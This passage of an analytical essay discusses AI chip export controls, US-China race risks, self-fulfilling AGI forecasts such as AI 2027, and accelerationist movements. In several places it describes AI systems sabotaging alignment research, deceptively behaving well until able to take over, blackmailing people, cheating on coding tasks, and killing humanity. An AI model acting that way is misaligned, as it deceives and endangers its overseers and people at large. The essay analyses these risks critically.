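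The claim also depends on several other conditions. Extra time has to improve security, which is plausible if the improvements require new buildings, vetted staff and redesigned hardware, but less so if the most useful one would come from the more capable AI that the company is postponing. Somebody has to make companies spend money on security, since a company that is not allowed to train a larger model has less reason to protect one quickly. Stealing earlier models must not be enough for China to build the more advanced ones itself, because, as felipecalerof argued, a slowdown gives thieves longer to steal what already exists. The claim could be true, but that depends mostly on how likely theft is, and there is little public evidence about that.

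### Chips, rivalry and the temptation to go faster

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own processors after the first bans, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress but still trailed Nvidia. American officials apparently came to think that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow this effort. If China becomes self-sufficient, the controls will no longer give the United States leverage, and any later treaty that tracks chips from the factory will also need inspectors in Chinese factories.

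Beijing restricted the H200 even after Washington had approved its export, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. It was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. This suggests that lifting the controls won't stop China's effort to make its own chips. However, four years of changing American rules may be a large part of why Beijing distrusts the supply. China had set targets for domestic chipmaking as early as 2015, so it would probably have pursued them without the controls, though the controls may have sped up the effort.

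Another criticism is that the controls intensify the race. In Grace's simple arms race, each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do, and a country that cuts off its rival's chips looks like it intends to win. So far the controls have made relations worse but have not ended talks between the two countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. Their governments had agreed two months earlier to hold a regular dialogue about it.

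The most serious criticism is that the leader may not use the extra time for safety. No export rule requires American companies to do so. A government that has restricted chip sales to stay ahead may find it hard to tell its own companies to slow down, and American opponents of AI regulation already cite the danger of falling behind China. If companies spend the extra months building more capable systems, the controls slow the rival without reducing the risk from the leader's own AI.

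### The triple risk of an AI race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would be dangerous in three ways. The United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The two countries could go to war. Humanity could also lose control of the AI that the winner builds.

They argue that a race could lead to war partly because both governments might believe they would win. Missiles and aircraft are fairly easy to count, but nobody can measure precisely what an AI system could do in a conflict. A race would also put more pressure on both governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. If one country seemed close to a system that could find the other's submarines or shoot down all its missiles, the other might attack first, even if its fear was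 unfounded. Taiwan, which China claims, adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction and would be unlikely to fight over it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to risk a nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

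Some researchers consider loss of control the new danger in a race to build AGI, since earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and going to war. Developers can build AGI faster if they don't make it safe, so a race rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. A race also leaves less time for alignment research, makes companies and governments more secretive, and discourages the United States and China from doing safety research together. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

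Aschenbrenner had argued that the danger of misalignment was a reason to race, because the leading country could be careful without losing its lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on several conditions. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to persuade Beijing to accept its safety regime, or disarm China without intolerable losses. An American monopoly would also have to stay out of the hands of an American dictator. Above all, the government in charge would have to care about alignment. They say that the Trump administration has declared global dominance in AI its goal and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

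The last point is the strongest, because it applies even if everything else in the plan succeeds. But it is an objection to trusting a particular government with a lead, and a different government could use the same lead well. It also doesn't show that a smaller lead would be safer, since two companies that are level with each other have even less time for caution.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. They regard the sale of H200s as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. The chips waiting in Hong Kong fit their view, since a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably have let them in. Alternatively,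 Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest in which having its own chip industry matters more than a year of faster training.

Even if Beijing isn't racing, the United States could lose its lead by halting AI development. Chinese companies would keep improving their models to compete for customers, which is enough to close a gap of a few months. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. That would only work if the government noticed in time, which is difficult when estimates of the gap differ by several months and Chinese companies may not release their best models.

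## AI 2027 and other forecasts that try to change what they predict

Governments act on estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI, whether or not those estimates are right. An American official who thinks China is a year behind has less to fear from a pause than one who thinks the gap is four months. People also act on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Investors who think it is close may pay for more chips and engineers, students may give up a doctorate to join an AI company or a safety group, and legislators may pass rules or fund a national programme. These decisions change how much compute and research go into AI, and therefore when transformative AI arrives.

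Some of these effects take much longer than others. A chip factory takes years to build and a doctorate takes about five, so a 2025 forecast of AGI in 2027 could hardly come true by persuading people to build factories or retrain. It could still lead people to move money between existing projects or prompt a government to intervene.

A forecast would also have had to attract about $20 billion to $40 billion of extra investment in 2023 to bring AGI forward by a month, based on Christiano's estimate of the effect of such investment that year. It would take more today because total spending is much higher.

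### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believe it, and self-defeating if their belief makes it fail. Suppose a forecaster has to choose between 2030 and 2035 as the year AGI arrives, and everyone believes her. If investors react, a forecast of 2030 leads them to pay for the data centres that make 2030 possible, while a forecast of 2035 leads them to spend slowly. Now suppose that governments react instead, and that AGI would arrive in 2030 without new rules. A forecast of 2030 alarms them into passing rules that delay it by five years. If the forecast is 2035, they do nothing and AGI arrives in 2030.

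| Published forecast | Arrival if investors react | Arrival if governments react |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2035 | 2035 | 2030 |

When investors react, either forecast comes true, so a correct forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the technology. When governments react, both forecasts fail, and no date the forecaster publishes will turn out to be right. In practice both groups react. If a forecast attracts investment that brings AGI forward by two months and prompts rules that delay it by six, AGI arrives four months later than it would have otherwise.

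One way to avoid this problem is to forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced that the AI Futures Project's dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been making this assumption, although their published explanations implied that they allowed for delays. A law that slows AI would not make such a forecast wrong. But the feasible speed depends partly on how much investors provide, so a forecast that attracts investment could still be self-fulfilling. And if governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was right.

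### How AI 2027 was a forecast and an appeal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project well known, was published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and over that year the company's AI goes from automating most coding to far surpassing humans at every cognitive task. Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research. The company carries on, an employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

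The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs successors that share its goals, governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. The new system turns out to be aligned, though the people who built it had too little time to be sure.

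According to the foreword to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote the first few months of the story, then the next few, until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and started again. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. Separate papers gave forecasts for compute, security, the AI's goals, and the dates of the main milestones.

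But the year in the title did not come from those papers. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came late in the project and mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning, so readers who thought the date came from the statistical model overestimated the model's role.

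The endings came about unevenly too. The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. Lifland said that they had tried for some time to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, in case a few months weren't enough to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics believable. (They later took on that problem in Plan A, as a recommendation.)

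AI 2027 says in its foreword that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It was also meant to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and Lifland told Filan that a story feels more pressing to readers than an abstract argument. These aims can conflict. If the story frightens a government into slowing AI, it will have started the intended conversation but become less accurate as a prediction. Lifland and his co-authors would presumably be happy with that result, but it means that accuracy can't be the only standard for judging the scenario.

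### Who read it, and what they did

The scenario quickly found a large audience. The Star covered it within a day or so of its publication, in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), and Yoshua Bengio recommended it to his readers. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it that May in an interview about the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction.

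Lifland said the attention AI 2027 received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought that many people who entered AI safety because of the scenario understood the danger more clearly than they would have if they had learned about it elsewhere. But he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the project had offered prizes for them.

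It is much harder to tell whether any of these readers changed the date. A vice-president who has read about a race with China might decide that the United States should slow down together with China or that it should hurry, and a mention in an interview doesn't reveal which he chose. Lifland's impression of new recruits leaves out anyone who read the scenario and went to work on making AI more capable. Slight evidence also suggests that the wider public barely noticed. The authors had predicted that AI would become much more prominent among the issues people care about, but the survey they had chosen showed no change, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as their biggest error. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure.

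To separate these possibilities better, researchers could give the scenario to a random half of a group of congressional staff, investors or computer science students, and compare the two halves a few months later. Differences in what they funded, drafted or applied for would matter more than differences in what they believed.

### How the authors graded and revised it

Much of the press coverage confused the forecast's mode with its median. "AI 2027" treated 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year for AGI. The median is the date by which the forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give AGI a 70% chance of arriving later, because that 70% can be spread over decades.

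The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained that The Guardian and other outlets had compared the old mode with newer medians, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The reports made the change look larger than it was. Their actual medians for AGI did move later during 2025:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
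|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors shared responsibility for the confusion with the journalists. Lifland accepted that the title had helped focus attention on one year, and the authors did not add a paragraph about their medians to the foreword until November 2025.

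In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its scenario against events and estimated that progress on the things it could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies seemed to be within two months of one another.

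How closely progress in coding ability matched AI 2027's prediction depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress ran at 66% of the speed shown in a graph the authors had shared, which contained an error, and at 104% of the speed in a typical run of their model in which AI automates coding by March 2027. A critic who writes as titotal had found several faults in the model and its presentation, and the authors corrected some of them.

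By August 2026 they put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Part of the increase may be because they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench. They also reported that the story had clearly missed on China. In it, the Chinese government had brought its AI companies together in a single national effort by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that this had happened.

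Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than the forecasters expected. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down substantially. At that milestone, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

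This last revision was based on an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The authors therefore put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the story's timeline.

That figure covers only one company and one measure, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they did not expect these to change the main conclusion. Despite these caveats, anyone who stopped paying attention after reading in January that AGI had been delayed would have missed most of what followed.

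### Aschenbrenner's call for an American effort

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was an even more openly political forecast that set out his plan for using an American lead. He extended the trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He also predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect such a system from spies or be trusted with so much power. He wanted this to happen, so his prediction was also advice to the government.

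Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The timing is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced this. The commission studies competition with China every year, and its members could have reached the idea through that work or from company executives who were already predicting AGI within a few years. Drafts, witness lists or commissioners' recollections could show whether the essay made a difference. The recommendation was also only advice, so even proof that Aschenbrenner inspired it would not show that he had brought AGI closer.

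*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade. This matters for his plan to spend part of the lead on safety, because the lead is shorter than he assumed if anybody can download a model close to the frontier.

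### An attempt to lower expectations

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They meant the title as a description of present AI, a prediction, and advice about how to treat it. They expected AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

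Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to replace the picture of AI as an approaching superintelligence because they thought it led to bad policy. They argued that restricting who may build powerful models could concentrate power in a few companies, and that governments should instead make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. Belief in their forecast could also delay advanced AI by giving investors less reason to pay for enormous data centres, or hasten it by giving governments less reason to limit them.

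METR's estimate doesn't settle the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor. Faster research inside Anthropic suggests that AI methods may improve quickly, which counts in favour of *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how long hospitals, courts and factories take to use those methods. The two groups differ most about whether an AI system could become dangerous before it has spread through the economy. In *AI 2027* it does, since the decisive events of 2027 take place mostly inside one company.

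### Forecasts by company leaders

The people who run AI companies also publish forecasts, and they have more than one reason to do so. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trends behind it held for only another year or two. Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal under which independent experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. Amodei argued for acting now because the timeline is short and Congress can take several years to pass a law. Investors could also take the short timeline as a sign that Anthropic will soon have something extremely valuable to sell.

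Amodei's interest in the outcome means that investors and policymakers can't treat his forecast as neutral, but it doesn't make him wrong. He recommends giving the government the power to block new models, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, and this suggests that he means what he wrote. The investor Marc Andreessen has explained proposals like this more cynically, saying that large companies want rules that keep smaller competitors out.

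Some people outside the companies have a financial interest too. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund named after his essay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's team includes a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. Investors have a reason to forecast carefully because they lose money if they are wrong, but they may also gain if others come to share their view.

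A company can also publish a target, which differs from a forecast because the company's staff can work to meet it. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A target like this may directly affect when such a system is built, by determining which projects get compute.

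AI leaders have made wrong forecasts before. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, marks as mostly false. Other forecasts are too vague to grade easily. Anthropic expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, found it unclear whether the company meant that this was more likely than not. Redwood predicted that events would clearly prove Anthropic wrong by mid-2027.

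Redwood expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has already doubled in speed, Redwood underestimated the pace. Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses" could still fail, because AI that doubles the speed of research falls far short of that.

### How AI came to look inevitable

Forecasters also influence people by suggesting that nobody can change the outcome. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini trace this idea through more than a century of writing on technology. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal use that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman machines were coming because progress was accelerating, intelligent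 machines would improve themselves, and the advantage of building them first was so great that people would stop at nothing to get it.

Vinge's last reason depends on what people believe. Fisher and Severini warn that believing in transformation creates pressure to move first. The race that follows looks like proof that nobody could have stopped it. Grace's examples of embryo editing and nuclear energy are evidence against Vinge's claim, because people held back from both technologies even though they promised an advantage.

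Fisher and Severini argue that the deepest disagreements about AI's future concern history and philosophy more than computer science. One such disagreement is whether growth will keep accelerating or level off. Bostrom based his expectations in *Superintelligence* partly on surveys of experts, most of whom had attended conferences run by the people surveying them and may have answered because they already took AGI seriously. Sceptics make assumptions too. Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth eventually levels off, fitted a curve with that shape to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

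This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a date certain. It is a weaker reason to distrust a forecast that gives probabilities and specific predictions, because others can check those whatever philosophy inspired them. *AI 2027* may well have drawn its idea of an intelligence explosion partly from Vinge, but that has no bearing on whether its predictions about revenue and coding ability were right.

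### Should forecasters consider the effects of publishing?

Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether forecasts do harm. The user titotal asked why people worried about AI would try to convince the public that it was coming soon. Investors who believed the date but ignored the danger would rush to put money into AI companies. Forecasters who turned out to be wrong would also find it harder to get people to listen the next time.

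Ben West, who had recently published research on the pace of AI progress, replied that he had worried about the first effect beforehand but didn't think it had happened. Most venture capital firms are too small to fund the leading laboratories, so the investors he met wanted to back start-ups that build products on existing models. He had not noticed a jump in Nvidia's share price. In his experience, people who really believed that AI companies could impose a worldwide totalitarian state within five years were nearly always frightened.

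West's experience is some evidence that a single research paper does little harm, though he noted that the people who contacted him were probably not typical. Share prices are also a poor guide to slow effects, such as a government gradually coming to think of AI as a race. Large investors probably pay more attention to companies' revenue than to scenarios, which would make the money matter less.

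Others worried that forecasts would cause panic and bad planning. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, complained that people were abandoning projects that would have the most impact in 2029 to look for faster and usually worse ones. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause. She argued that anybody with a strong plan shouldn't need to revise it with each new forecast. She made an exception for *AI 2027*, which she thought did much more than give a date.

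The commenter tlevin replied that dates matter for many decisions. Campaigners need to persuade different people depending on whether the current American administration or the next one will make the most important choices about AI. Donors need to know whether to spend now or save, and students need to know whether they have time for a doctorate. Elmore's demand for a pause may be right on any timeline, but even a campaign for a pause has to decide how quickly to spend its money. All of these decisions depend on whether advanced AI is five or twenty years away, but a difference of a few months seldom affects them.

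Forecasters could try to avoid causing a race by keeping short timelines to themselves or by publishing later dates than they believe. Publishing false dates would be dishonest and would mislead the safety researchers and officials who most need to prepare. Once readers learned that forecasters adjusted their numbers to influence people, they would have reason to ignore all the forecasts. Staying silent would avoid lying, but it would leave the public with forecasts from company leaders, who have no similar reason to keep quiet.

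Forecasters who publish can still influence how people react. Elmore noticed that many warnings give a carefully researched date but leave readers to work out what it means for them. Readers who learn only that superintelligence may arrive in 2027 could reasonably conclude that their country should build it first. They are less likely to conclude this if the same document explains why the winner of a race might lose control of what it built, and what governments could do instead.

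## The campaign for faster AI development

Some people who expect transformative AI soon want to speed up its development. A few, such as Altman in 2023 and Aschenbrenner in 2024, have argued that an early start or an American lead would make a catastrophe less likely. Most of the people covered in this section think the danger is small and the benefits justify going faster.

These two groups would respond to different evidence. If somebody showed that a pause would not create a large compute overhang, Altman would have less reason to want an early start, even if he still thought AI was just as dangerous. Someone who puts the danger near zero has no reason to care about overhangs, and would change their mind only if they saw good evidence that people could lose control of advanced AI.

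### Who wants AI sooner

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with a post by Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who also runs a chip start-up. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he starts from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy. He regards life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and wants people to follow the "will of the universe" by building bigger and smarter civilisations. But even if nature has this tendency, it doesn't follow that people should help it along. A reader of the post imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

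Jezos has a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. He says regulators steer the economy badly because they have incomplete information and simple models of it, while competing companies try many things and keep what works. He compares this to a theorem in biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. The comparison fails for the worst risks, because selection only works on a population that survives its failures. Companies can learn from a competitor's bankruptcy, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that caused human extinction.

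He also has no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move into machines. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends him against the charge that he would accept a murderous AI, on the grounds that he doesn't expect one. The commenter thinks the main disagreement is about whether markets alone make AI behave well.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. TechRadar quotes its best-known passage on AI, which begins "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives AI might end. The first question is weaker than it looks because a halt to general-purpose models would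 also slow medical research that uses them. Answering the second requires numbers, which Bostrom has since tried to supply.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded the start-up Mechanize in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI systems practise jobs, beginning with software engineering. Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Fortune reported that Elmore of PauseAI US called him a traitor. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the founders' plan makes sense given their beliefs, including that AGI is still fairly far off and that faster development won't make its problems harder to solve.

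Leading the Future, a network of political committees, has a narrower aim. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that it supports candidates who want one national set of AI rules instead of a different set in each state. The Trump administration also wants a single national set of rules, mainly to promote economic growth and compete with China. Neither bases its case on the claim that faster progress makes AI easier to control.

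### Does technology repay its risks?

Andreessen's appeal to history can be set out in three steps:

1. For centuries, new technologies have made people richer and healthier, despite accidents and frequent warnings.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. AI will therefore probably do far more good than harm, so people lose by waiting for it.

The first premise is broadly true, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose people have introduced a hundred major technologies and none has killed everyone. If each had carried a 3% risk of doing so, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that humanity would have survived them all. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of a few per cent from the next technology, which would be very high for a risk of extinction. People could also only ever observe a record of survival, because nobody would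 be left to examine it if one of the technologies had killed everyone.

The second premise is also doubtful because full automation, if Mechanize achieves it, could make the world much richer without making most people better off. During the industrial revolution, employers and governments still needed workers, which helped workers claim a share of the gains. The Substack author keller points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that citizens whose labour nobody needs would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers.

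### Finding problems through use

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by the founders of Mechanize, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. The founders point out that people made cars and planes safe by using them, noticing faults and improving the next version. They expect AI to go through a long period in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily conquer anyone. They argue that developers can fix dangerous faults that appear during this period, before AI becomes powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

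Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them and fixed what went wrong. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do list worrying behaviour, including models that blackmail people or cheat on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it doesn't show that AI has alien motives.

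That last answer is not very reassuring, because a system with ordinary human vices and far more than human power would also be dangerous. A larger weakness is that the argument assumes faults will show up in time. If an AI system behaves well until it is able to take over, as Christiano feared, developers will see no fault to fix. Experience with weaker models would help only if the methods that work on them also work on one that could take over.

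Even if the argument is right, it supports gradual release rather than speed. If developers need six months to notice, understand and correct a fault, they get three attempts in an eighteen-month takeoff but only one in a six-month takeoff. Someone who trusts this method should want the middle period to last as long as possible. On this view, faster progress before that period would do no harm, but Mechanize wants to automate the whole economy quickly.

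### Can anyone choose technology's course?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that runs into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor in the end. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technology usually appears soon after it becomes possible, whoever happens to invent it.
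2. Societies give up a technology only if it has good substitutes or takes a long time to pay off.
3. AI that can do whole jobs has no good substitute and pays off quickly.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and those who hold back only change who builds it and when.

To support the first premise, they point to inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, taxes and professional armies, though their civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

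The second premise is meant to explain the apparent exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but several built nuclear weapons, which nothing else could replace. Human cloning and embryo editing would both take a long time to give a country an advantage, so we can learn little from one generation of restraint.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, disputes Mechanize's account of history. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Drago also objects that no evidence could disprove Mechanize's theory. If a society never develops a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology didn't offer a decisive advantage, and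 if a technology arrives late, Mechanize can say that it was always going to arrive.

These examples show that a useful invention can be delayed for centuries, but they come from societies with far less trade and competition than today's. It would be surprising if nobody ever built AI that could do most jobs, provided it is possible and civilisation survives. Kulveit gives a better reply in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, noting that humanity may become better at acting together. Past failures to coordinate would then be weaker evidence of what people can do in future.

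The conclusion also matters less than it seems to, because Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, and most people who want to slow AI are asking for a delay. Someone who wants ten more years for alignment research can agree that superintelligence will come eventually. It also matters whether defences against superintelligence exist by then and, if some builders would be more careful than others, who builds it.

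The argument is stronger against a single company holding back than against a rule that binds every company. If Hall had given up his experiments, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. Similarly, a careful AI company that closed tomorrow might delay its rivals very little. A rule that binds every company would leave no rival to continue the work, but it is much harder to achieve, because a long delay needs nearly everyone to take part, while one company can speed up development alone.

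By the same reasoning, Mechanize can't claim much credit for bringing automation closer. Drago says that people who think an outcome is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit for it. This is a little unfair, because the founders claim only that they can change the date. But if Mechanize can bring the date forward, the date is open to choice, and whether an earlier date would be better depends on how dangerous AI is.

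### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023. He agreed that technology has usually done far more good than harm and that delaying it deprives people of significant benefits, but he made an exception for superintelligent AI. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 10%.

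Buterin's alternative, which he calls d/acc, is to accelerate technologies that help people defend themselves. These include vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, tools for checking disputed claims, and infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds a concern about concentrated power. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, because he fears a world government built to control AI almost as much as uncontrolled AI.

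In January 2025 Buterin added that if legal liability for AI companies proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. He wants to speed up most technology but be able to slow AI sharply, a position neither Andreessen nor Jezos would accept.

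Defensive technology helps most against people who misuse AI. Clean air protects a city from an engineered virus whether a terrorist or an AI system designed it, but a superintelligence blocked by one good defence could look for another way to attack. It is also hard to tell which tools are defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and it protects people only if the engineers repair the flaws first.

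Drago applies a similar idea to jobs. He wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive before other companies replace those workers, and cites renewable energy as a precedent. Governments subsidised it long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. This is a good example of people choosing to speed up a technology, but a safer alternative doesn't by itself hold back the dangerous one, since countries still burn a great deal of coal.

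### Money, elections and laws

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its $125 million came from donors including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). It followed a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, which *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes as building a very large fund, punishing opponents and helping allies in both parties.

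The network's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. It spent about $8 million against him. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

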